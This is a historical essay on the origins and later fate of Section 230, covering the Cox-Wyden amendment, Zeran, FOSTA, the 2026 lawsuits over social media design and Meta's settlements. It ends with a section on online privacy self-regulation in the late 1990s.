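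They named it the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act. The text survives in an unofficial copy, EPIC's *Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act*, and had three main provisions. The first barred treating an online service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information from a content provider. The second protected services and users from liability for blocking offensive material in good faith, or for giving others the tools to block it. The third denied the FCC any authority over the "economic or content regulation" of the internet. The bill did not require services to moderate, and federal criminal law and intellectual property law still applied.

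According to EFF's timeline, the House sent the bill to a subcommittee on July 10, and the subcommittee never sent it back. No committee held a hearing on it. The sponsors could now pass it only as an amendment to the telecommunications bill, and they spent July promoting it. They demonstrated new blocking software, and the press release from that event is in the same archive as the Interactive Working Group's report to Senator Leahy. The Center for Democracy and Technology told Congress that month that the working group had more than 85 member organisations.

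On July 26 Prodigy issued a press release headed "Supported by Its Competitors and in Congress". It quoted Cox and Wyden's warning that the court ruling would discourage companies from offering family-friendly services. Prodigy was still a defendant, so the statement was useful to it in the libel case as well as in Congress. Its competitors had reason to support it, since a rule that treated Prodigy as a publisher could apply to any service that began to screen content.

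The House took up the amendment on the morning of August 4. Cox was to have ten minutes and an opponent another ten, according to the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995). The chairman asked twice whether anyone wanted the opponent's time, and when nobody did, Wyden took it.

Early in his speech Cox cited *Time*'s cover story on pornography, which relied on the Rimm study that critics had discredited a month earlier. Both Exon's allies and his opponents used it. Cox did not want the FCC to become a "Federal Computer Commission" with an army of bureaucrats. On the libel cases, he said Prodigy faced stricter liability because it had tried to control offensive material, and "that is backward." Wyden brought blocking software onto the floor and told members that parents could buy it at their neighbourhood computer store. Zoe Lofgren, who represented part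 of Silicon Valley, compared Exon's bill to holding a postman liable for the contents of a plain brown envelope. Pat Danner of Missouri proposed itemised bills, like those for long-distance calls, so that parents could see what their children had looked at.

Only Edward Markey of Massachusetts expressed a reservation. The floor text in the Congressional Record was broader than the June bill and denied the FCC authority over "content or any other regulation" of the internet. Markey pointed out that telephone and cable services might one day merge with the internet, and he wanted Congress to be able to revisit the question. Cox replied that FCC regulation, including regulation of prices, would freeze or slow the technology. The House then adopted the amendment by 420 votes to 4. None of the four opponents had spoken in the debate, so they gave no reasons there.

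The size of the majority is weak evidence that members wanted broad protection for online services. *What's in a Name?* (Kosseff, 2019) explains the vote partly in political terms. The House could not ignore online pornography after the Senate had acted, and this amendment was the main alternative to Exon's. Members could vote for it and tell their constituents that they had acted to protect children.

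### What the conference committee changed

A conference committee of members from both chambers then combined the House bill, which contained the Cox-Wyden amendment, with the Senate bill, which contained Exon's, and kept both amendments. According to Cox, 84 senators had already voted for Exon's amendment and could not easily reverse themselves on pornography, so the Senate's negotiators would accept Cox-Wyden only if Exon's provisions stayed in, and the House's negotiators agreed. Rozenshtein, in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, considers the committee's reasons unclear. Cox's account is plausible, but he was an interested participant writing 26 years later.

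The committee also rewrote parts of the Cox-Wyden text.

| Subject | House text, August 1995 | Final law, February 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information the shield covers | Information from "an" information content provider | Information from "another" information content provider |
| Layout | Hosting and blocking in one subsection | Separate numbered parts for hosting and for blocking |
| FCC | No authority to regulate the internet | Provision deleted |
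| State law | States may enforce consistent laws | The same, plus a bar on claims under inconsistent state or local laws |
| Communications privacy laws | No exception | Exception added |

The change from "an" to "another" mattered because the bill defined a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. Someone who posted a libel met that definition and was also a "user" whom the bill protected. Read literally, the House text would have stopped a court from treating the author as the speaker of their own words. "Another" limited the protection to material that came from someone else. It also supports Cox's point, which he has stressed ever since, that a service that helps create illegal material loses its protection for that material.

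The new layout separated the protection for services that leave other people's material up from the protection for services that take material down. This made it clearer that a service did not have to block anything to qualify for the first.

The committee deleted the FCC provision, which Cox had described on the floor as one of the amendment's two basic purposes. Markey had hoped the committee would reconsider the provision, but no record explains why the committee removed it entirely. The final law still declared a policy of keeping the internet market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but that statement of aims is much weaker than an explicit denial of authority. The FCC's power over the internet would depend on the rest of communications law.

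The added sentence on state law had the largest practical effect. Libel and most negligence claims are matters of state law. The House text allowed states to enforce laws consistent with the new section but did not address inconsistent ones. The final text provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state or local law. This preemption stopped states from imposing additional liability. Kosseff (2023) observes in *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* that these last two changes together turned a bill largely about keeping the FCC from regulating the internet into one about protecting online services from lawsuits.

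Cox has since argued that the law's essential purpose was a uniform national policy, because a website would struggle to follow a different liability rule in every state. This patchwork frame may well have been part of his thinking at the time, since the June bill already opposed state regulation of the internet. But nobody used it during the House debate, and the sentence that did most to achieve uniformity was added later.

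The committee explained very little of this. Its 214-page report devoted three paragraphs to Section 230, and those emphasised overturning the Prodigy ruling. Both chambers approved the final bill on February 1, 1996, and Kosseff doubts that most members knew about or understood Section 230 when they voted. The civil liberties groups that sued over the indecency provisions a week later did understand it and left it out of their challenge, so it survived when the Supreme Court struck down Exon's main provisions in 1997.

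### Who was behind the bill

Cox describes the law as the work of two legislators with an idea. In the familiar version, he reads about the Prodigy ruling in a newspaper and takes the problem to Wyden. In his 2022 paper, he first studies Exon's bill and decides to write an alternative. He also knew the Prodigy problem from experience, because he subscribed to both Prodigy and CompuServe and preferred the one with some moderation. He credits the bill's success to colleagues in both parties, including Speaker Newt Gingrich.

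Another account gives more of the credit to lobbyists and nonprofit groups, who had been working on an alternative to Exon for months. The Interactive Working Group had been active since January 1995. Its March letter had objected to making companies liable for messages they only carried, and it had been preparing a report on parental tools since Leahy's request that month. Kosseff's 2019 article supports this account. It traces many of the bill's findings and policy statements to the group's report, and it describes the Center for Democracy and Technology as working on the draft bill with Cox, Wyden, technology companies and civil liberties groups.

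The first point is less certain because the working group delivered its report on July 24, more than three weeks after Cox and Wyden introduced a bill that already contained the findings. The sponsors probably worked from an unpublished draft, because the same people were helping with both documents. Some of the language may also have passed from the bill into the report.

The coalition also appears not to have prepared this particular bill. In June, as the Senate debate approached, the Center for Democracy and Technology was still urging support for Leahy's proposal, which would only have ordered a study. The part of the Cox-Wyden bill that answered the Prodigy ruling could not have existed before May 24, when Ain issued the ruling. The ACLU, a member of the coalition, liked the bill's approach but saw "some real problems" in the amendment, according to CRA, an association of computing researchers.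 The sponsors promised to work with the ACLU on those problems.

Kosseff interviewed both sponsors for his book, and they seem to have had their own reasons for acting. *The Law That Keeps Twitter Free From Lawsuits* (Kosseff, 2019), an excerpt from the book, describes Cox's free-market views and Wyden's interest in technology jobs. Wyden asked why anyone would invest in a technology company "if they thought they would be held personally liable". Neither man needed much persuading, then, but the coalition gave them arguments, allies and a good deal of the text, and it co-wrote at least the findings.

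Through no effort of its own, the coalition also faced almost no opposing lobbyists. Kosseff found little evidence that any interest group seriously opposed the bill, and the sponsors did not remember any. He told ProPublica that the lobbyists were busy with issues such as long-distance telephone competition. The House proceedings of August 4 support his account. Shortly before the Cox-Wyden debate, Lofgren complained that she was tired of hearing from the local and long-distance telephone companies. Marcy Kaptur of Ohio entered into the record a Common Cause study of nearly $40 million in political contributions over ten years from telephone companies, broadcasters and cable interests. The people with most to lose from the liability shield were future victims of online libel or harassment, and no organisation represented them.

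### Child protection and deregulation

Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that the sponsors, Cox and Wyden, were "very clever" to associate a deregulatory scheme with protecting children. Congress was worried about children and pornography, he said in Daily Journal's *The law that built the internet and continues to test the courts* (2026).

The text of the bill gives this argument some support. Congress could have reversed Ain's ruling with a narrower law, under which a service would not become a publisher merely by screening messages. Cox and Wyden's sentence also protects services that screen nothing, which, as Rozenshtein points out, was not needed to overturn the ruling. The ban on FCC regulation also went well beyond child protection. When Cox defended it on the floor, he talked about the need to price internet use so that more people could share the network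 without overcrowding it.

But Cox and Wyden were open about the deregulation. "Internet Freedom" came first in the bill's title, the FCC ban was in the section's heading, and Cox told the House about both aims. Markey understood the ban well enough to object to it. The protection from lawsuits over whatever users posted escaped notice. Kosseff found that the sparse press coverage in 1995 mentioned filtering and the limits on government regulation, but not this broad immunity. The parental empowerment frame probably obscured the liability shield more than it obscured the sponsors' dislike of regulation.

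Cox and Wyden have always said they had both aims. In a 2023 Supreme Court case, they told the justices that Congress wanted to protect services' ability to publish what users write and to encourage services to remove illegal or offensive material. They are not neutral witnesses. Cox has campaigned against repealing the law, and the host of an interview with FIRE, a free speech group, said he had written an article warning that repeal would kill the internet. But the 2023 statement resembles what they said in 1995, before they had a law to defend. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, also accepts both aims. He told the *Daily Journal* that the sponsors wanted a policy that would curb problems online without restricting growth.

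The emphasis in descriptions of Section 230 has changed since 1995, when Prodigy's press release quoted the sponsors on family-friendly services. *30 Years of 230*, a collection of the sponsors' statements from the technology trade association NetChoice, presents the law's purpose as letting websites host users' posts without fear of trial lawyers. Some critics have instead put more emphasis on decency. The law professor Jed Rubenfeld argued that Congress wanted to rid the internet of offensive speech, relying partly on the name Communications Decency Act and on a statement by Exon. Kosseff replied that the House had adopted Section 230 as an alternative to Exon's approach, and that the two share a name only because the conference committee put them in the same part of the final law.

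Both aims can be sincere and still conflict. A service that is free to remove offensive posts but faces no liability for leaving them up needs some other reason to remove them. The sponsors expected parents to provide one by choosing services that met their standards. When Ain ruled against Prodigy, he had likewise expected these customers to pay enough for a family service to cover the cost of its lawsuits.

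## What became of the case for Section 230, 1997 to 2026

Cox and Wyden had told the House that online services would clean up their own sites once the law stopped punishing them for trying. The first major appeal under Section 230 involved a service that the victim of a hoax had contacted repeatedly.

### Zeran v. America Online

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an AOL bulletin board to advertise T-shirts that joked about the dead. The message told buyers to call a Seattle number and ask for "Ken." The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts and could not easily change it because he ran his business from home. AOL told him it would remove the message but would not publish a retraction. More messages appeared, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio host in Oklahoma City then read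 the first message on air and urged listeners to call him.

Zeran sued AOL in April 1996, two months after Section 230 became law. He argued that Congress had abolished only the publisher liability that Ain had imposed on Prodigy, so AOL was still liable as a distributor once it knew about the messages. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected the argument in the Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997). He treated distributors as one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran complained.

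The court thought the statute's plain language required this result, according to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*. Wilkinson also gave practical reasons. Anyone can complain about a message, and if services became liable on receiving a complaint, they would have to make a quick legal judgment each time. Deleting the message would nearly always be safer. He added that no service could check every one of its "millions of postings", in a passage quoted in RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content*.

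In FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a lawyer objects that Wilkinson found a broad free speech purpose in a provision Congress wrote to encourage screening. The objection is only half right, because the statute's findings also praise the internet as a forum for political discourse. Critics have a stronger argument about distributors, whom the text does not mention. Justice Clarence Thomas made that point in 2020, when he suggested that courts had read the law too broadly.

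The decision changed what a service risks when it ignores a complaint:

| Rule | Can a service be liable for a message nobody there noticed? | Can it be liable after ignoring a valid complaint? |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher rule (the Prodigy ruling, 1995) | Yes | Yes |
| Distributor rule (the CompuServe ruling, 1991) | No | Yes |
| Section 230 after *Zeran* | No | No |
| American copyright law since 1998 | Not if it meets certain conditions | Yes |
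| European Union law since 2000 | Not usually | Yes |

Other courts followed *Zeran*, sometimes reluctantly. In 1998 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a libel claim against AOL over Matt Drudge's gossip column, which AOL promoted to subscribers and paid $3,000 a month to carry. The judge wrote that without Section 230 he would have sided with the plaintiffs. The California Supreme Court adopted the same reading in 2006 and acknowledged that it had troubling consequences. By then Section 230, which Congress had presented as a reward for services that policed their users, gave the same protection to services that did not.

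### The claim that it made the modern internet possible

Supporters' largest claim for Section 230 is economic. Anupam Chander, a law professor, made the best-known academic case for it in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014). He argued that other rich countries also had engineers, capital and universities, yet American companies came to dominate online services. He attributed much of the difference to American lawmakers and judges, who in the 1990s limited companies' liability for users' actions and imposed few privacy rules. Europe, Japan and South Korea were stricter on both counts.

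The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of Section 230. Chander's argument also covers privacy and copyright, and the United States had a huge single-language market and far more venture capital. Europe protected services too. Since 2000, its law has shielded hosts that do not know about illegal material and remove it promptly once they find out. YouTube grew under a similar condition for copyright claims in the United States, because Section 230 does not cover copyright.

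Studies that quantify the benefit also have difficulty isolating the effect of Section 230. A 2017 report by the consultancy NERA estimated that weakening online services' liability protections would eliminate 425,000 American jobs and cost the economy $44 billion a year. The Internet Association, a trade association for large online companies, commissioned the report, and the estimate combined Section 230 with the copyright rules. The economist Josh Lerner found that venture capital investment in American cloud computing rose relative to Europe's after a 2008 court decision reduced the legal risk, but that decision also concerned copyright. Section 230 took effect nationwide at once, so economists have no unaffected group of American companies for comparison.

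Individual cases do show that liability changes what companies offer. In 2021 Australia's highest court held that news organisations were publishers of the comments readers left on their Facebook pages, and CNN soon blocked Australians from its pages. Universal Music sued Veoh, an early rival of YouTube, over users' uploads. Veoh won under the conditional copyright shield but went bankrupt in 2010, before the appeal was over. YouTube, which had Google's money behind it, survived a $1 billion claim from Viacom. These cases support a narrower claim than the slogan does, namely that American companies would probably still have built search engines, shops and social networks without Section 230, but open comment sections and review sites run by a few people would have been riskier and likely fewer.

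### The claim that immunity would encourage moderation

The sponsors also predicted that services free from legal risk would moderate more. In *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017), the law professor Danielle Citron and the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes argued that the courts had extended protection to sites that encouraged abuse. One was The Dirty, a gossip site whose operator chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. A jury awarded a teacher $338,000 over posts about her sexual history, but an appeals court reversed the verdict under Section 230 in 2014.

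Matthew Herrick's case shows the problem on an ordinary commercial service. His former boyfriend set up fake profiles in his name on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men came to Herrick's home and workplace looking for sex. Herrick and others reported the profiles about a hundred times. He sued Grindr, but the courts dismissed the case.

Citron and Wittes proposed protecting only services that take reasonable steps against unlawful uses. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, would instead deny protection to services that show deliberate indifference to harmful content. Her group's 2017 survey found that someone had shared, or threatened to share, sexual images of about one in eight American adults without their consent. The survey could not measure how much of this harm a different liability rule would have prevented.

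Eric Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor, replies that a reasonableness standard would remove what makes the shield useful. A judge can decide from the complaint alone whether a claim concerns someone else's post, but deciding whether a company moderated reasonably requires documents, witnesses and often a trial. He also expects such a rule to push services either to remove anything doubtful or to stop reviewing posts at all. EFF adds that people would use complaints to silence critics, and that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe.

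Copyright law already works by complaint, and it gives this worry some support. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample drawn from 108 million removal requests. About 4 percent of the sampled requests targeted material that did not match the work in question, and another 28 percent were of doubtful validity for other reasons. Most of the requests came from automated systems, so complaints about libel or harassment might be more accurate, though they would also be harder to judge.

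Experience since 1997 supports a weaker version of the sponsors' prediction. Large services did build moderation departments, and Facebook said in 2019 that about 15,000 people reviewed posts for it. Section 230 made this legally safe, but the companies seem to have done it to keep advertisers and users and to avoid bad publicity. When those motives weakened, two large companies cut back their moderation, and neither lost any legal protection. X, formerly Twitter, cut its moderation staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech.

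### The industry divides over sex trafficking

Backpage, a classified advertising site that made most of its money from sex advertisements, prompted the first major change to the law. Three women who had been trafficked through the site as minors sued it, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred their claims. A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had removed words such as "Lolita" from advertisements before publishing them. Backpage might have lost its protection under the existing law if a court had found that these edits helped create the illegal content, but Congress changed the law without waiting for such a ruling.

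The Internet Association, whose members included Google, Facebook and Amazon, opposed the Senate's bill in August 2017 as too broad. On November 3 it endorsed a revised version that limited state prosecutions to conduct that also broke federal law and tightened the definition of assisting trafficking. These changes let the association say it had won concessions, but the timing suggests that the companies also did not want to be seen defending Backpage. That same week, lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter had faced hostile senators over Russian interference in the 2016 election. EFF, the Center for Democracy and Technology and several groups representing small companies continued to oppose the bill.

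In the 1990s, online services and civil liberties groups disagreed about whether to bargain with Senator Exon but ended up in the same lawsuit. This time the largest companies broke with their allies. The House passed the bill, known as FOSTA, by 388 votes to 25, and the Senate passed it by 97 to 2, with Wyden one of the two opposed. It took effect in April 2018. FOSTA allows state prosecutions and victims' lawsuits over certain sex trafficking offences despite Section 230. It also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote prostitution.

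Facebook went further in March 2021, when Mark Zuckerberg told a House committee that large platforms should keep their protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful material. A platform would not be liable for individual posts that its systems missed. Facebook already had such systems and smaller rivals often did not, so critics saw the proposal as an attempt to write Facebook's own practices into law. Zuckerberg said the standard should vary with a platform's size, which answers part of the criticism, but somebody would still have to define "adequate". The proposal was also close to what Citron and Wittes had wanted.

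Microsoft and Uber left the Internet Association that November, and it closed at the end of the year. Its members had become rivals with different interests, particularly over antitrust law, and it could no longer speak for all of them on Section 230, among other subjects.

### What FOSTA did

Craigslist closed its personal ads within two days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums around the same time. Federal agents seized Backpage on April 6, 2018, five days before President Trump signed the bill. They relied on older criminal laws, which Section 230 had never blocked.

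In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had used the new crime once in three years. They had more experience with other available charges. The office also found that the market had scattered and some sites had moved abroad, making it harder to gather evidence. Federal appeals courts later read FOSTA narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that victims can sue a website only if the site's own conduct broke the trafficking law. In 2023 another appeals court upheld FOSTA against a First Amendment challenge, partly by limiting the new crime to aiding and abetting prostitution.

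Sex workers appear to have borne much of the harm. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a sex workers' group, 72 percent of 98 online respondents said FOSTA had made their income less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The sample was not random, and Backpage's seizure would have caused some of this harm even without the new law. Opponents correctly predicted that cautious companies would remove lawful speech, but broader warnings that a single exception would undo Section 230 did not come true, and the largest platforms kept growing. The sponsors' promise that victims would be able to hold websites to account has proved only partly true.

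### From infant industry to "Big Tech"

The case for helping online services was easy to see in 1995, when the web was new and Wyden worried that personal liability would scare off investors. The law made no distinction by size, so the same protection applied when some services had billions of users. Because it prevents more lawsuits for companies that carry more posts, the largest companies soon received the largest benefit in absolute terms. In 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, called Section 230 a gift to the technology companies.

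The new frame attracted politicians who wanted opposite things. Many Republicans thought platforms removed too much conservative speech, while many Democrats thought they left up too much harmful material. Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. Joe Biden had also called for revoking the law. Politicians in both parties agreed on repeal but not on what should replace the law, and this disagreement has probably protected Section 230 more than any lobbying campaign.

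Section 230's defenders answer that small services depend on it most. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, estimated in 2019 that even a successful early motion to dismiss costs between $15,000 and $80,000, and that a case that reaches the exchange of evidence can cost more than $500,000. Unlike a large company, a volunteer-run forum cannot pay that. Engine has an interest in the argument, but Veoh's bankruptcy is consistent with it. However, small sites that profit from abuse, such as The Dirty, also depend on the immunity more than Google does, which was Citron's complaint.

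Two bills before Congress would repeal Section 230. Lindsey Graham introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) on December 17, 2025. Its five Republican and five Democratic sponsors included Charles Grassley, who had read *Time*'s cyberporn story into the record thirty years earlier. The bill would repeal the section two years after enactment. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity for Tech Companies* that the deadline would "force Big Tech to come to the table", so the bill is partly a bargaining device. A House bill would end the protection sooner, on December 31, 2026, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*.

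Civil liberties groups describe the same law as a protection for users. In *With 230 repeal bill, Dems target 2026 as year online protest organizing* (2025), the campaign group Fight for the Future called Section 230 "the Internet's first amendment" and warned that repeal would endanger protest organising and information about abortion. When the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt spoke for repeal at a Durbin event, Techdirt said in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* (2026) that he had got almost everything about the law wrong. MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reported that Durbin renewed his call for repeal after two jury verdicts in March. The Senate bill had not reached the floor when he and the Republican Josh Hawley appeared at the Capitol with survivors of online sexual exploitation, according to Medill, Northwestern University's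 journalism school.

### Suing over design

While Congress debated repeal, plaintiffs found a way around Section 230. Because the law covers only other people's information, they sued over the design of the product instead of users' posts. If a child stays up until three in the morning watching videos, a claim that the service should not have shown a particular video fails, but a claim that endless scrolling, autoplay and late-night notifications are unsafe for children may succeed, because the company designed those features itself.

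In an early case in 2021, the Ninth Circuit allowed parents whose sons had died in a car crash to sue over Snapchat's speed filter, which recorded how fast a user was travelling. In 2024 the Third Circuit went further in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. It held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, which would greatly reduce Section 230's protection for any service that ranks posts.

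Two juries applied the design approach in the same week of March 2026. New Mexico had sued Meta over children's safety, using evidence from investigators who posed as children online. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that on March 24 the jury found the company had misled the public and exploited children's inexperience, and set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations. Much of this case concerned Meta's own statements about safety, which Section 230 has never covered.

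The Los Angeles case the next day tested the design theory more directly. A 20-year-old woman, KGM, testified that she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and had become addicted. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* that the judge told jurors to disregard the posts and videos she had seen. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 percent of the harm and YouTube for the rest. Two of the twelve disagreed throughout. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause, but under California's test social media only had to be a substantial factor.

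Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial in June. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) quotes her finding that the design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". Meta called the theory an attempt to get around Section 230. The company has a point, since few children would stay awake for an endless feed of dull videos. But it still makes sense to ask whether the design makes the harm worse, as one could ask about a casino's lighting and free drinks, even though they would not keep gamblers at the tables without the gambling.

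The New Mexico judge faced this difficulty when choosing a remedy. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category usually applied to problems such as pollution. He reasoned that Section 230 did not block the state's claim because it concerned the effects of design features, not third-party content (New Mexico Courts, 2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm, but declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay, partly because doing so might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, as Hendrix (2026) reported in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. If changing those features would regulate how Meta presents content, it is harder to argue that a lawsuit over them is unrelated to content. The judge did order other measures for users under 18 in New Mexico, including a limit of 90 hours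 a month, restrictions on AI chatbots and warnings on the platforms, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. Meta said it would appeal.

### A defence to liability

Four days later the Ninth Circuit ruled on a more technical question that affects thousands of similar suits. A trial judge in California had dismissed some of the claims against Meta under Section 230 and let others proceed. Ordinarily a company must wait until its case ends before appealing, but it can appeal earlier to protect a right that a trial would destroy, such as some officials' immunity from being sued. Meta argued that Section 230 gave it such a right.

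Its main evidence was the sentence the 1996 conference committee had added, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. In an opinion reprinted by FindLaw, the court read the sentence as a statement about preemption. The judges pointed out that the committee called its changes to the House text "minor modifications", an odd description for a new right to avoid trial. They concluded that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not immunity from suit, as another federal appeals court had held in 2016. The committee's three paragraphs are weak evidence of what Congress intended, but the court also relied on a general rule that Congress must create a right to avoid trial explicitly.

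Judges can still dismiss a case at the start, and as EFF explained, the ruling concerns when a company can appeal if they do not. Mike Masnick (2026), who edits Techdirt, overstated the change when he argued that the court had removed the part of the law that mattered, the early dismissal of weak cases. But the effect is serious for a small service, which may have to pay for years of litigation before a higher court can correct a mistake, and may settle a case it would have won. The privacy group EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, said in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court had avoided deciding how far Section 230's protection extends.

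Section 230 still defeats some claims outright. Another Ninth Circuit panel applied it in 2026 against plaintiffs who sued Meta over its role in Myanmar, although the judges criticised the result, according to *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to define the law's reach. In August it filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) against a Nevada ruling. It filed another against Massachusetts, arguing that the state wants to hold it responsible for third-party content, according to MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026). The justices could have defined the law's reach in a 2023 case but decided it on other grounds.

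Meta settled with the states before getting an answer. A federal trial over their claims began on August 18, eight days after the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus another $5 billion if rival platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. A federal judge has since approved the agreement with the 29 states in the trial, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

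According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 get a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Parents also get better supervision tools, and an independent auditor checks that Meta complies. The settlement's restrictions apply by default, whereas the 1995 coalition had offered parents software to install if they wanted restrictions.

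## Online privacy and the promise of self-regulation, 1997 to 2001

Online services had offered filters as an alternative to a law on indecency, and in the late 1990s they offered self-regulation as an alternative to a law on personal data. Commercial websites were asking visitors for their names, addresses and incomes, and tracking them with cookies, small files that a site stores on a visitor's computer to recognise it later. Federal law protected a few kinds of record, such as credit reports and video rentals, but not personal information in general. The government agreed to hold off while it measured the companies' progress.

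### The 1997 Framework

On July 1, 1997, the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy statement whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. The White House reasoned that online business was changing so fast that rules would probably be outdated by the time governments enacted them. Clinton also directed federal agencies to follow the Framework's principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997).

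The White House's approach to privacy relied on awareness and choice. If companies disclosed what they collected and why, people could choose sites whose practices they liked, and the market would determine how much privacy they got. This framing made a posted notice seem like the natural remedy and drew attention away from limits on collection, which Europe was adopting. A 1995 European directive allowed companies to collect data only for specified purposes, as Debra Valentine, then general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained in a paper on American privacy law. The directive also barred companies from sending Europeans' data to countries without adequate protection. American companies with European customers therefore needed a credible system of privacy protection even if Congress did nothing.

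The White House warned that if private efforts failed to protect privacy, "we will reevaluate this policy". It was firmer about children, who might not understand what information they were giving away, and wrote that "government action may be required" if nobody dealt with the problem promptly. In January 1998 the Commerce Department published a discussion draft, *Elements of Effective Self-Regulation for Protection of Privacy* (NTIA, 1998), which made clear that companies would have to do more than announce principles.

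### The first count

The FTC enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it had been studying online privacy since 1995. In June 1998, it announced that 40 of its staff had spent two weeks that March searching more than 1,400 websites. They recorded what personal information each site collected and whether it told visitors anything about its practices. Of 674 sites chosen to represent American commercial sites as a whole, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent disclosed anything about what they did with it. Of the 111 most popular sites, 71 percent disclosed something. Of 212 children's sites, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and only 1 percent got a parent's permission first.

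The Commission judged the industry by four principles that government agencies in the United States, Canada and Europe had developed since 1973. Notice means telling people what data a company collects before collecting it. Choice means letting them refuse further uses, such as marketing or sale to other companies. Access means letting them see and correct their records, and security means protecting those records. The Commission added that these principles would not work without enforcement. It found that the industry's existing guidelines generally encouraged notice and some choice but left out access, security and enforcement.

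All five commissioners voted to release the report, in which the commission asked Congress for a law on children's data and promised recommendations on adults' data by the end of the summer. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write new guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*.

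### The Online Privacy Alliance

Later that month, on June 22, nearly 50 companies and trade associations announced the Online Privacy Alliance, whose members included AOL, IBM, AT&T, Time Warner and Procter & Gamble, according to Microsoft (1998), which joined the same day. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Direct Marketing Association also belonged, and the group later grew to more than 80 members. Its adviser and main public voice was Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner who knew what the Commission wanted.

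The announcement came one day before a two-day Commerce Department privacy summit in Washington. Tech Monitor described it as a pre-emptive appeal for public sympathy. The Alliance had guidelines ready but no plan to enforce them, and said it would have one by September 15. *Daley* (Nicholls, 1998) reported that Commerce Secretary William Daley told the summit he was disappointed, and that companies that broke the rules had to face "meaningful consequences". He admitted he had taken criticism for supporting an industry that some people thought was only buying time.

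The plan appeared eight weeks early, when Varney presented it to Tauzin's subcommittee on July 21, according to InternetNews' *Privacy Alliance Responds to FTC Pressure*. At the same hearing, the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, gave the industry until the end of the year to show it had broad and effective programmes. In his prepared statement, *Consumer Privacy on the World Wide Web* (Pitofsky, 1998), he also offered Congress a model law to use if the industry did not. The law would have required all commercial sites to follow the four principles, but a company that obeyed an industry code approved by a federal agency would have been in compliance. The Alliance's guidelines could have become such a code, although the government would have set the minimum requirements.

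These dates leave little doubt that the threat of a law determined when the companies acted. They don't show that the promise was insincere. The first privacy seal programme was already a year old, so part of the work had started earlier.

The guidelines committed each member to post a policy that covered what it collected, how it used the information, whether it gave the information to others, and what choices people had. Members also had to secure the data and, where feasible, let people see it. The Alliance did not check compliance or penalise violations itself, but left both to outside seal programmes.

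### Privacy seals

A website in a seal programme pays a fee, agrees to follow a code and displays a logo, which the programme can withdraw if the site breaks the code. An electronic commerce consortium and the civil liberties group EFF founded TRUSTe, the first such programme, which opened in June 1997. From December 1998, its licences required sites to meet standards based on the Alliance's guidelines.

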